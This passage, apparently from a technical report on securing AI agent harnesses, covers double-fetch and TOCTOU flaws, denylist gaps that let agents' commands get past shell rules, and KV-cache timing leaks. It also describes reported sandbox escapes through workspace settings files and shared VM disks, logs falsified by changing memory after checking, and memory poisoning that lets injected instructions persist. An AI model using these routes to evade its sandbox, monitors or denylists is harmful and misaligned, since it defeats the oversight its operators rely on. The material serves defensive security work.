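Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 211 research works and 61 deployed systems. They call it a widespread misconception that interface safety is a separate problem from isolation. Often only the isolation layer has a record of which memory belongs to which component, so checking whether a pointer is legitimate requires its help. Deployed sandboxes do work, and the one in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, has limited the damage from flaws that would have let attackers run code. But people have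 also reported interface flaws in OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome, all of which have security-minded developers. Lefeuvre and colleagues expect interface flaws to become the main vulnerabilities if this kind of isolation spreads.

### Return values

The caller is also at risk because it receives data from the tool. The 379 sandbox flaws that ConfFuzz found let the untrusted component harm the code that used it.

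Checkoway and Shacham, in *Iago Attacks* (2013), studied an extreme case, a trusted application running on a hostile operating-system kernel. A supervisor prevents the kernel from reading or changing the application's memory, but the application still relies on the kernel to answer its system calls. They showed that the kernel could make the application act against its own interests just by choosing which integers to return. In many cases, the kernel could make the application carry out arbitrary computations. Even a program that only requested one block of memory was vulnerable.

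In another of their examples, a web server relied partly on its process number, which the kernel supplies, to keep the secrets of its encrypted connections distinct. The kernel never guaranteed that the number would serve this purpose, and the method fails if a hostile kernel gives two processes the same number. Checking the number's format would not help, because a repeated number looks normal.

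These experiments used a general model of such protection and did not break any particular product. Checkoway and Shacham concluded that the approach suits specialized programs with a small, carefully considered interface better than ordinary, unmodified programs. Cui, Zhao and Lie add in *Emilia* (2022) that a program is vulnerable only where it uses a return value unsafely. Their tool looks for those places by altering the return values of system calls.

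Tools return values to the harness, such as the path of a saved file, the address of the next page of results or a count of items. If the harness opens a returned path itself, the tool determines which file the harness reads. The harness should therefore check a path from a tool as strictly as a path from the model.

### Command strings

A command string is the hardest argument to check because it is a short program. The shell first splits the string into words, fills in variables, expands wildcards and may run other commands to produce parts of the text. It then finds the program named in the string, which interprets the remaining words by its own rules. To predict the effect, a checker would have to account for how the shell and every installed program behave and the environment they will run in, but many checkers just compare text.

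*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how agents that work through a terminal usually screen commands. A denylist blocks some, an allowlist permits others, and the user or another model decides on the rest. Chen and Lin argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, since users approve nearly every request. But a denylist rule matches the text of a command, and commands with quite different text can do the same thing to a file.

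Their definition of fragility is based on what commands do. A denylist targets an operation, such as deleting a certain file, if it blocks at least one command that performs it. The list is fragile for that operation if the machine has another command that performs it and that the list doesn't block. The fragility rate for an operation is the fraction of lists targeting it that are fragile.

Chen and Lin measured this with a tool called ShellSieve. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the documentation for each command and proposed file operations that the command might perform. ShellSieve then ran the command on specially marked files in a sandbox and checked whether the operation happened. Failed proposals went back to the model for up to five rounds of repair. The reported gaps are therefore based on commands that worked in a test.

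Chen and Lin applied ShellSieve to 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode. They considered seven kinds of operation: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. Of the lists that targeted a given kind of operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind. For each agent separately, the rate stayed above 46.2% for every kind. Lists from popular projects were somewhat less likely to be fragile for four of the seven kinds, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars.

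For every operation except deletion, less widely used commands were more likely to get past the lists, which suggests that list writers had not thought of them. Commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. List writers may have left the versatile commands available on purpose, for legitimate work. Obscure features do not seem to be the main cause, because the short public help pages for most of the overlooked commands describe the relevant ability.

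On average, a denylist needed 217 more commands to block reading completely, 98 to block creating a file, 97 for writing, 54 for deleting, 39 for copying, 11 for changing the owner and 3 for changing permissions. A denylist may be workable for something that few programs do, such as changing permissions. It is a poor way to stop an agent from reading a file, because many programs read files and any newly installed program could give the agent another way to do so.

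The true rates are probably higher, because the model cannot generate every possibility and the study did not test combinations of commands. However, Chen and Lin infer each author's aim from the list, and they assume an attacker who knows the list and controls the agent's commands. An author may have written a rule only to catch a model's most common mistakes, and the rule may do that quite well, but it is unlikely to stop an attacker or a model that tries another method after a refusal.

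Sandbox designers have mostly not addressed this problem. Among the papers Rashidi surveyed, none on isolation tested its defense with policies this flawed, and every enforcement mechanism was designed on the assumption that the policy contained no errors. Kernel rules at least avoid the problem of matching text, because they apply to the file a process tries to open, however the command was written.

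### Three ways to read a file

Suppose a harness runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. It gives the model a `read_file` tool meant for files in the project folder. Code inside the sandbox can change that folder at any time.

In the simplest design, the tool opens any path the model gives it. The operating system restricts the tool only to files the developer's account can read, so the model can use it to read login keys or another client's files outside the project folder. An instruction in the tool's description to stay in the project folder does not prevent this.

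A more careful design checks the path first. The tool works out the full path, resolving any `..` (which means the parent folder) and any symbolic links (entries that redirect to another path). It confirms that the result is inside the project folder and then opens the file by name. Even a correct check guarantees only that the path led to a file in the project at the moment of the check. The kernel looks up the name again when the tool opens the file, and sandboxed code may have changed a link in the meantime. The check must also interpret paths exactly as the kernel does. One that compares only the first characters, for example, would accept a neighboring folder whose name starts the same way. The design is sound if the check is correct and nothing else can change the folder during the call, but these conditions rarely hold in an agent's workspace.

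The safest design gives the tool a handle to one directory. When the session starts, trusted code opens the project folder and keeps the handle. For each request, the tool passes the kernel this handle and a path relative to it, using the Linux call `openat2` with the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. Whatever path the model supplies, the kernel refuses any lookup that leaves the directory. According to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, it also rejects all absolute paths and absolute symbolic links. The kernel checks the path during the same lookup that opens the file, so there is no second lookup that could resolve the path differently. The tool then reads from the file handle that the kernel returns and does not use the path again.

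The guarantee has some limits. If another file system is mounted inside the folder, the lookup can enter it unless the tool also sets `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks "magic links", which are special entries, mostly under `/proc`, that can lead out of a container. That may change, so the manual advises programs to block them explicitly. If the folder is changing during the lookup, the kernel sometimes cannot rule out an escape and returns an error. The tool may try again, but it must not fall back on an ordinary open. Any passwords stored in the project folder are still readable.

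The handle also restricts only this call. The tool's process still has the developer's permissions, so a bug elsewhere in the tool could let it open another file by name. Running the tool in a process whose only access to files is through the directory handle would remove that risk and bring the design much closer to Hardy's.

### Designing safer arguments

A tool's arguments should allow only what the tool needs. A tool that runs tests can take a name from a fixed list of test suites instead of a command. A tool that cancels jobs can accept only identifiers that the harness has already listed for that user. A model can output any text, so an identifier alone does not prove that the model may use it. The harness has to keep a table of what each identifier stands for in the current session and reject all others. Similarly, for complex objects, Lefeuvre and colleagues advise keeping data that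 the receiver cannot safely check behind a small set of functions that can check each operation. They suggest that if this is impossible, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

The receiver should parse an argument once, at the boundary, and pass on the resulting structure, because another component that parses the original text again may interpret it differently. For instance, the harness can start a program without using a shell by giving the operating system the program's file and a list of separate arguments. The shell's rules then don't apply, though the program still interprets its own options.

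Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend checking data as soon as it crosses the boundary. Meged, in the Help Net Security report, recommends checking it again when it is used. Both are right because the two checks cover different things. The receiver can check an argument's format on arrival, but only the stage that publishes a result can detect that the result is about to become public.

A component that needs a resource should receive a capability, which is a handle that carries the access rights for that resource and that use. Examples are a read-only handle to one folder or a token for one repository. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives agents time-limited capability tokens and revokes them as soon as a subtask ends, so that agents cannot reuse them for another purpose.

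Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that components exchange file paths and open files themselves, because sharing the C library's open-file objects makes it unclear which side should close the file and when. Exchanging paths is reasonable if each side opens the files with its own limited permissions. The confused deputy problem arises when a less privileged component chooses the path and a more privileged one opens it.

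Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older permission mechanisms sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both. Hardy's company had built an operating system based entirely on capabilities, so Hardy had a stake in this view. But the warning is relevant to agents, because they mostly run on ordinary operating systems and will have to combine capabilities with the older mechanisms. Researchers also have little evidence on how much capabilities would add to a good sandbox. Rashidi found that they have almost never compared capabilities and sandboxing on a shared benchmark.

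A coding agent still needs a shell, and no narrow argument type can cover every command a developer might want to run. The harness should treat the shell's argument as an untrusted program and run it in a sandbox with as few permissions as the job allows. It can keep a denylist to catch common mistakes.

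## Why is copying data safer than sharing memory?

Components on both sides of a boundary can access shared memory at the same time, so the sender can edit a message after the receiver has approved it. Even an ordinary number can change after it is checked. File paths carry a similar risk, because a path can pass a check and then lead to a different file if another program changes the folder. Puncer Kugler (2023), in *Rustproofing Linux (Part 4/4 Shared Memory)*, notes that programs often share memory to avoid the overhead of copying, which matters for large data.

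### A length that changes after the check

Suppose a sandboxed program passes messages to a host program through shared memory. Each message starts with its length, and the host program accepts messages of up to 4,096 bytes.

| Time | What happens | Length in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender writes a message with a length of 64 | 64 |
| 2 | The receiver reads the length, confirms that it is within the limit and reserves 64 bytes of its own memory | 64 |
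| 3 | The sender changes the length | 4,096 |
| 4 | The receiver reads the length again and copies 4,096 bytes into the space for 64 | 4,096 |

At time 4, the receiver overwrites 4,032 bytes of memory that it may have been using for something else. This can crash the receiver or, at worst, let the sender take control of it. The flaw is called a double fetch because the receiver reads the same shared value twice, once to check it and once to use it. Checking the limit again at time 4 would not help, because 4,096 is also an acceptable length, even though it exceeds the space the receiver reserved.

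A program can rely on an earlier check of a value only if the value cannot change between the check and its use. Security researchers call a violation of this rule a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, or a stale check.

The receiver can satisfy the rule by copying the data before checking it. It reads the length into its private memory once, checks that copy and uses only the copy from then on. It then copies 64 bytes of content, starting after the length field, and checks those before using them. The sender can still change the original, but the receiver never reads it again. If the sender edits the content during copying, the receiver may get a mixture of old and new bytes, but the check still works because it examines the same bytes the receiver will use.

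### Checks in front of the kernel

A system-call wrapper intercepts a program's request to the kernel, checks the arguments and passes the request on. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) tested three wrapper systems for Unix-like operating systems. They looked secure because programs could not bypass the wrappers or tamper with their code.

The weakness was in arguments that the program passed as pointers, such as file paths and network addresses. The wrapper copied the data from the program's memory and checked it, but the kernel later made its own copy instead of using the checked one. Another thread of the program could change the data in between, so the kernel could act on data that the wrapper had not checked.

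One of the three systems, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, came with 23 wrappers for Unix. Watson successfully attacked some of them, inspected the rest, and found that 16 had at least one flaw of this kind. Some of the sound wrappers relied only on the system call's number or on information the kernel kept about the process, which the program could not rewrite.

The gap between check and use often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles in that toolkit, or roughly 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. In Systrace, which sent each decision to a separate process, the gap exceeded 100,000 cycles. Watson's attacks worked every time on both, so the shorter gap gave no real protection.

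Watson also falsified a log. A prerelease version of Sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's rights, used Systrace to log commands, and he made it log a different command from the one that ran. A monitor that reads an agent's actions from memory the agent can still change could similarly record a different action from the one the agent took.

Watson examined several repairs. One is to make the program's memory read-only during each call, but this disrupts legitimate programs whose other threads need to write to the same page (the fixed-size block in which the processor manages memory). CerbNG, the third system in the study, used this method, and its protection had flaws. Under message passing, the program passes all the arguments to the kernel in one bundle, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same values. Another repair moves the check into the kernel, which can run it while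 holding a lock on the object involved.

Linux Security Modules, a framework for adding checks inside the kernel, takes that last approach, and Landlock builds on it. A supervisor that pauses system calls, as in Sandlock, can have the same problem if it reads an argument from the program's memory and then lets the kernel read it again.

### Double fetches inside the kernel

Kernel code also has this flaw, even when no wrapper is involved. The name "double fetch" comes from a 2008 study of Windows, according to Bentham's Gaze's *Double-Fetch Situations Turn into Double-Fetch Vulnerabilities* (2017), and a 2013 study found 89 potential cases in the Windows kernel.

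In *How Double-Fetch Situations turn into Double-Fetch Vulnerabilities*, Wang, Krinke and colleagues (2017) searched the Linux source code for patterns typical of double fetches and found 90, 57 of them in drivers. A refined search of the Linux, FreeBSD and Android kernels found six previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable. The maintainers patched all six.

Most double fetches are harmless, and kernel programmers often write them on purpose. Xu, Qian and colleagues, in *Precise and Scalable Detection of Double-Fetch Bugs in OS Kernels*, give the example of a message that can be up to 4 kilobytes long but is usually 64 bytes or less. Always copying the maximum would waste memory and time, so the kernel reads the size first and then fetches only that much.

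Xu and colleagues treat repeated reads as a bug when four conditions hold:

- The kernel reads the program's memory at least twice.
- The reads overlap.
- The kernel relies on a relation between them, such as the stated length matching the reserved space.
- Nothing guarantees that the relation still holds after the later read.

The tool DEADLINE treats the values in memory as unknowns and uses a solver to look for values that would break the relation between repeated reads. Linux had more than 1,000 places with repeated reads. DEADLINE found 23 new bugs there and one in FreeBSD. It cannot rule out other bugs, because it skips some code and only partially explores loops.

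The study describes four repairs, which apply to the earlier example as follows.

| Repair | What the receiver does |
|---|---|
| Override | Replaces the later length with the 64 it read first |
| Abort on change | Compares the two lengths and rejects the message if they differ |
| Incremental fetch | Starts the later read after the length field |
| Single fetch | Reads everything once and then checks the copy |

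Fixing bugs one at a time leaves the undiscovered ones in place. *SafeFetch*, by Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida, describes a more general defense. The first time a system call reads some of the program's memory, the kernel saves a private copy. If the same call reads that memory again, the kernel supplies the copy.

Copying adds little overhead because most system calls read little or no data from the program's memory. In a sample of 317 million calls, about 64% read none and another 29% read one block. Double fetches occurred about once every 1,277 calls. On a standard set of latency tests, SafeFetch increased latency by 4.4% on average, compared with 35.9% for Midas, an earlier defense that traps writes to whole pages.

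Duta and colleagues also put a known bug back into Linux and ran a public exploit against it, in 11 runs of a million attempts each. The double fetch succeeded at least ten times in each run without SafeFetch and never with it.

### Queues between virtual machines and hosts

A virtual machine usually exchanges data with its host through shared queues. *CleanQ* (2019) describes a common design, the "virtqueue". It has a table of memory buffers, a ring of entries that the guest's driver has offered to the device, and a ring of entries that the device has finished with. The rings record which side should be using each buffer, but they do not stop the other side from writing to it.

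Xen Project's *paravirtualized drivers incautious about shared memory contents* (December 2015) disclosed double fetches in the host-side drivers of Xen, a hypervisor. A malicious guest could use them to crash the host and possibly take control of it. The cause was not fully visible in the source code, because a compiler may assume that ordinary memory does not change unexpectedly and turn code that appears to read a value once into machine instructions that read it twice.

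The fix was to copy each request into private memory before examining it, but a bug in some versions of the GCC compiler could make the copy ineffective for certain data layouts. Xen's own protocols did not use those layouts, but Xen Project warned developers of other protocols to check. The compiled program, as well as the source code, must therefore copy the data before examining it.

In Xen's case the host needed protection from the guest, whereas confidential virtual machines encrypt a guest's memory to protect it from the host. The host still handles the network and disks, so the guest must leave some memory unencrypted for exchanging data. Linux usually does this with a bounce buffer. When a network packet arrives, the host writes the data into a shared area, and the guest's kernel copies it to private memory before the driver reads it. Slides from the KVM Forum (2024) list protection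 against stale checks among the benefits of bounce buffers.

The bounce buffer protects the packets but not the queue. The rings and the table of buffers stay in shared memory because both sides use them constantly. Drivers also have to check what they copy, because copying does not correct a bad value. In *VIA*, Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues (2021) fed altered data to 22 Linux drivers in a test environment that imitated the bounce buffer. They found 50 cases of missing checks, with problems in 20 of the drivers. The drivers were mostly written for trusted devices.

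Adding distrust to an existing interface has been difficult. In *Towards (Really) Safe and Fast Confidential I/O* (2023), Lefeuvre, Chisnall and colleagues reviewed about 40 changes that Linux developers had made to harden the virtio drivers, which use virtqueues. Twelve of these changes reverted or amended earlier hardening. They also point out that bounce buffers copy everything, including data that no one could fetch twice. They argue for new interfaces that assume distrust from the start, which could copy data only where necessary.

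Copying can also protect the sender. A Linux driver encrypted and decrypted messages directly in shared memory, so the host might have seen data that the guest had not finished encrypting, or altered a message while the driver was working on it. Glaze (2023), in *virt/coco/sev-guest*, proposed that the driver do this work in private memory and copy whole messages to or from shared memory.

### Designs that avoid shared writable memory

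WebAssembly shows how a system can make copying the default. A basic WebAssembly module can pass only numbers to another module. To pass text, it gives the text's position and length in a memory that both modules can access. In the Component Model, a newer layer on top of WebAssembly, components never import, export or share memories, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Components*. They interact only by calling declared functions, which can take text and other structured data as arguments.

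Suppose one component passes the file name `café.txt` to another. In the common text encoding UTF-8, the name occupies 9 bytes.

1. The caller stores the name in its own memory, say at position 1,024, and makes the call with the numbers 1,024 and 9.
2. The runtime confirms that those 9 bytes lie within the caller's memory.
3. The runtime calls the receiver's allocation function, which reserves space in the receiver's memory, say at position 5,000. The runtime checks this location too.
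4. The runtime copies the bytes, rejecting invalid text and converting the encoding if necessary.
5. The runtime calls the receiver's function with the numbers 5,000 and 9.

The receiver never gets the number 1,024 and could not use it to reach the caller's memory. If the caller changes its text after the call, the receiver's copy stays the same. Text in the reply goes through the same process in the other direction. As with other uses of WebAssembly, the isolation depends on the runtime.

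Separate processes can get a similar guarantee from message passing. When a harness sends a request to a local MCP server through a pipe, the kernel copies the bytes into its own buffer and then into the server's memory, so the two programs do not need to share any memory.

For large data, a system can transfer ownership of a block of memory instead of copying it, removing the sender's access before the receiver checks the contents. The data does not move, but the kernel has to update the tables that control access and make sure no processor core still uses an old entry. A virtqueue transfers ownership only by convention, so if the two sides distrust each other, the hardware or the kernel has to enforce the transfer.

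Sealed memory is another substitute. On Linux, a program can create a file that exists only in memory, fill it, and add seals that permanently block writing and resizing. The kernel rejects the write seal while any program still has a shared writable view of the file. The receiver has to confirm the seals are in place before checking the contents, because an unsealed file looks much the same.

These substitutes are usually slower than copying for small messages, because changing access to a page has a fixed overhead. In confidential virtual machines, a page also loses its contents when it switches between private and shared, so the guest has to copy the data somewhere else anyway (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2023, *Bifrost*).

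In one test in the Bifrost paper, on a simulated confidential machine, the bounce buffer used 19.45% of processor time. Only about half of that was spent on copying, and the rest on bookkeeping. The paper's design, also called Bifrost, skips the bounce buffer for encrypted network traffic. The guest decrypts incoming data straight from shared memory into private memory, so decrypting the data also copies it. The guest must read the shared data only once, which Bifrost ensures with a separate mechanism.

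### What a copy costs

Copying time is roughly the amount of data divided by the copying speed. The table uses illustrative data sizes and assumes a single copy on one processor core at 10 gigabytes per second. That speed is realistic for an ordinary computer, since plain memory copies ran at about 8 to 15 gigabytes per second on the desktop-class processor in the SafeFetch study.

| Data | Size | Time to copy |
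|---|---|---|
| Tool call with its arguments | 4 KB | 0.4 microseconds |
| Large tool result | 1 MB | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Complete log of a long session | 100 MB | 10 milliseconds |
| Model cache for a long context | 10 GB | 1 second |

The last row refers to the key-value (KV) cache. As a model processes text, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. The serving software keeps them so the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. Suppose a model has 48 layers, each with 8 groups of keys and values, 128 numbers per group, and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes, and a context of 50,000 tokens needs about 9.8 gigabytes.

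A harness can always copy tool calls without a noticeable slowdown. In the healthcare deployment described earlier, model calls took half a second or more, and copying a 4-kilobyte tool call takes less than a millionth of that time. Logs are also quick to copy because they grow one event at a time, so the monitor can copy each event as it arrives. Even copying the whole log for a later review would take a fraction of a second. Performance is therefore not a good reason to let an agent keep write access to the memory that holds its tool calls or logs.

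The case for sharing is much stronger for tensors, the large arrays of numbers that models compute with. Copying a 10-gigabyte cache takes a second and uses another 10 gigabytes of memory. Graphics processors copy data within their own memory much faster than the table assumes, but that memory is expensive and often full. Model weights do not change during normal use, so programs can share them through read-only memory. The cached results for text the model has already processed do not change either, and serving software can reuse them across requests.

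### What a shared model cache can reveal

Reusing a cache avoids both computation and copying. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, the server can process that opening once and use the results for both. Many prompts begin with the same instructions or documents. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) notes that reusing the results often cuts the delay before a response starts by as much as 73%.

The shorter delay can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker who sends many guessed prompts and notes which responses start unusually quickly may be able to reconstruct part of another user's prompt. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the service and never reads or changes the cache. Making the memory read-only prevents double fetches, which depend on a writer, but it does not prevent this leak, because the information is in the timing. The leak resembles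 the covert channels that Lampson described.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, credits Song, Pang and colleagues with the first such attack on a shared KV cache. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), they demonstrated the leak on their own installations of popular serving software. They also tested commercial services from the outside and concluded that several, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI, shared caches in ways that exposed them to timing attacks. Providers may have changed their caching since those tests.

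The most direct defense is a separate cache for each user. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this type of defense raised the median delay before the first token by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. On smaller models, the delay grew several-fold as load increased. This is a substantial slowdown for a service with many users and common prompts, though the measurements come from researchers promoting an alternative.

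Other defenses keep some of the sharing. Song and colleagues suggested that servers share cached text only in blocks of several tokens, so that an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly, but a correct guess then saves more time and is easier to detect. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing ordinary entries and keeping sensitive ones private. Yan and Zhang object that this relies on a classifier to recognize sensitive text, and anything the classifier misses stays exposed.

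The Mirage system shares the whole cache but sometimes hides the time this saves. It counts how many different continuations people try after a sensitive opening. An attacker has to try many, because each response reveals very little, while a normal user tries few. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage delays the whole response so that the server appears to have found nothing in the cache. The graphics processor can work on other requests during the delay.

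Mirage reduced the success of three published attacks to about the level of random guessing in tests on 500 text samples and three models. It still reveals some information before the count reaches the limit, which might be enough for an attacker who only needs to distinguish between a few possible answers, such as a yes or no in a standard medical form. Mirage does not prevent other leaks, such as the number of tokens in a response.

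*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how the attack's timing signal becomes unreliable when requests compete for the server. A provider should not rely on this for protection, because an attacker can wait for a quieter time. A separate cache for each customer is safer for confidential prompts. Sharing a cache is reasonable for public text, such as standard instructions that anyone may read.

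### What copying does not fix

Copying a message fixes its bytes but not the state of whatever they refer to. If a harness copies the path `reports/latest.txt`, the agent can no longer change that copy, but a program with access to the folder can still replace the file. Watson made the same distinction in 2007, noting that message passing ensures that the checker and the kernel receive the same argument, but not that it means the same thing both times. Working from an open file handle, as in the earlier `read_file` example, prevents such a swap. If another program can still write to the open file, the receiver also has to copy its contents.

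If a web page contains an injected instruction, an exact copy contains it too. Copying prevents the attacker from changing the text after a filter has examined it, but the model may still follow any injected instruction the filter missed.

Finally, a copy can go out of date. SafeFetch makes an exception for one read in the Linux call `futex`, which lets a thread wait until a value in memory changes. The kernel must read the current value, because an old copy would make the call misbehave. Agents face the same problem when they act on a saved copy of a file or a list of running jobs. The copy ensures that the agent acts on the same data it checked, but that data may be out of date. If an action depends on the current state, the component that holds the state should check it as part of the action. For example, a file service can reject an edit if the file has changed since the agent read it.

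## What goes wrong when both sides share files or stored state?

Shared memory is a risk while the two programs using it are running, but a shared folder remains a risk afterwards because a program on the host may open a file hours after the agent wrote it. Coding agents usually work in a workspace, the project folder they may read and write. The developer's editor, version-control software and build tools use the same folder from outside the sandbox.

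### Project files that start programs

Many project files contain instructions for other programs. An editor's settings file can name a program to start when the project opens. Git, the version-control system most developers use, can run helper programs named in a repository's settings. These instructions let a new colleague download a project and have the tests and formatting tools work immediately.

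Suppose a sandboxed agent may write only in the workspace, and it changes the code editor's settings file there. The kernel allows the write. Later the editor, which runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, reads the file and starts whatever program the file specifies. Text from the agent has determined what runs on the host, even though the sandbox worked as designed. The editor is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, but it acts some time after the request.

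Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI systems, published a series of such cases in July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with the files it writes. Security controls often focus on the agent's own process and miss what those outside programs do.

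Sometimes a stranger wrote the file before the agent started, as with the Claude Code flaws that took effect before the user trusted a project. In the simplest case Anthropic describes, the harness read the project's settings at startup and ran a command they contained. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user accepts, and it advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The delay protects against a hostile download, but not against an edit the agent makes after the user has trusted the folder. NVIDIA warns that harmful settings added to a shared repository can also affect everyone who later copies it.

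### Pillar's four failure classes

Over several months, Pillar's researchers found and reproduced seven issues across the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They grouped the issues into four classes.

| Failure class | Issues | Design flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist sandbox | 1 | The sandbox allowed everything except listed operations, and the list was incomplete | Deny everything by default and allow what the job needs |
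| Workspace settings that act as code | 4 | A program outside the sandbox trusted files the agent could write | Protect those files, or restrict the program that reads them as tightly as the agent |
| Commands approved by name | 1 | The harness treated a command as harmless whatever its arguments | Judge the whole command, including its arguments, folder, settings and side effects |
| Privileged local service | 1 | The agent could reach a service with more access to the host than the agent had | Block the service unless the task needs it |

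The local-service issue affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The service was Docker, whose control socket can give an agent the same access as the host, as in Perot and Chen's setup.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that the sandbox itself held in all seven cases. That is accurate for the four issues with workspace settings, but not for the denylist sandbox, whose own rules left a way to run code outside it. The difference affects which fix works. Moving the agent into a microVM would probably have contained the denylist failure, but it would not help with a settings file in a shared folder, because the host's editor would still read the file.

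Cohen and colleagues list fixes for all five issues outside Antigravity, and OpenAI treated the Codex flaw as a high-severity bug and paid a bounty for it. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them, judging the flaws difficult to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web, Google patched neither flaw.

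Google has a point that the attack is hard to carry out, since it fails if the user declines to trust the repository or the model ignores the instructions. But developers often open unfamiliar repositories, and a sandbox is there mainly for when the model follows bad instructions. Google could reasonably fix other bugs first, but the difficulty of the attack is a poor reason to leave this one in place. Pillar sells a product that watches for these handoffs between agents and host programs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a general problem, but the other vendors' patches support its individual findings.

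A list of protected files is a denylist, so it can have gaps like the command denylists that Chen and Lin studied. In one of the Cursor issues, the sandbox's rules covered Git's settings in their usual location, but Git can also use settings stored elsewhere. The list must also cover settings files that do not exist yet, because the agent could create one.

Pillar recommends asking the user before an agent creates or changes anything that the host runs automatically, whereas NVIDIA would block such changes even if the user approves. NVIDIA's rule is safer, since many users approve prompts without much attention, but it prevents an agent from carrying out ordinary requests such as setting up a project's editor or test automation.

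Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether each file came from the user, a downloaded repository or the agent. An editor could then apply the user's settings automatically and refuse the agent's. But most programs that read these files were written before agents existed, so their developers would have to add support for these records.

### Claude Cowork's shared disk

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It originally ran code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, and the user chose which folders to connect. On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that the virtual machine on a Mac had access to much more than those folders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*.

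*Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Cowork shared the Mac's entire disk with its virtual machine and allowed the virtual machine to write to it. Only the virtual machine's administrator account, root, could see the shared disk. Researchers gained root access through a recently disclosed flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel. The agent could then read and change any file that the logged-in Mac user could, including login keys and cloud credentials.

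Sharing the whole disk removed the virtual machine's usual protection for the host's files, leaving only a permission check inside the guest to keep the agent away from them. Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argued that patching the kernel was not enough, because similar flaws appear regularly and each would expose the host's files again.

Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders or, failing that, making the shared disk read-only. The first option is much better because an agent that gains root access in the virtual machine finds no other host files there. A read-only disk would prevent changes but still expose the user's credentials.

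According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. A later version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who still ran it locally remained exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had run local sessions, which exposed them to the flaw. The estimate doesn't measure how many were attacked.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Cowork's first version, in which the virtual machine could access only the chosen workspace and a settings folder on the host. Anthropic later moved some parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine, and that redesign may have introduced the whole-disk share. Either way, a customer who relied on Anthropic's description would have misjudged what a flaw in the guest kernel could expose.

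According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each cloud session gets its own temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it sends a request to the desktop app, which opens files only in connected folders and checks each request against the user's permissions. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own device before October 6, 2026 still run locally.

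Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, quoted in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), explained the move mainly in terms of convenience. Users disliked that the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and slowed their computers, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. The new design is also safer in one respect, because the app can refuse an individual request, whereas a shared disk gives standing access. But the files that the agent opens go to Anthropic's servers, and the agent can't reach the computer while the app is offline. The desktop app also has to resolve paths as carefully as the `read_file` tool described earlier. And if the agent edits a settings file in a connected folder, programs on the computer may still act on it.

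### Notes that steer later tasks

Many agents have a long-term memory, which is text that the harness saves and puts into the model's context in later sessions, such as a note that a user prefers short emails. Memory also lets an injected instruction outlast the task in which the agent read it. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday, save a note based on it, and follow the note on Thursday while doing something unrelated. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more of their context between sessions, including project instructions and the saved state of scheduled tasks.

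*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports tests of this kind of attack on several agents, each paired with four language models. The researchers planted one malicious note per scenario and later gave the agent one harmless request that should make it retrieve the note. On average, the agents stored the note in 98% of cases, and notes went on to influence their behavior at an average rate of 60%. None of the agents had an active defense, so a well-protected product might do better. One combination of agent and model resisted partly because it struggled to carry out the requested tasks, so a low rate was not always a sign of safety.

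Two of the systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, stored fewer of the notes because they rewrite content before saving it, but this is only a partial defense. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of five memory systems, 60.75% of attempts to plant text in Mem0 succeeded at first, and 77.42% succeeded after the researchers optimized the text. Planted text affected later tasks in all five systems, though to very different degrees, and it still worked when earlier sessions had filled the memory with other material.

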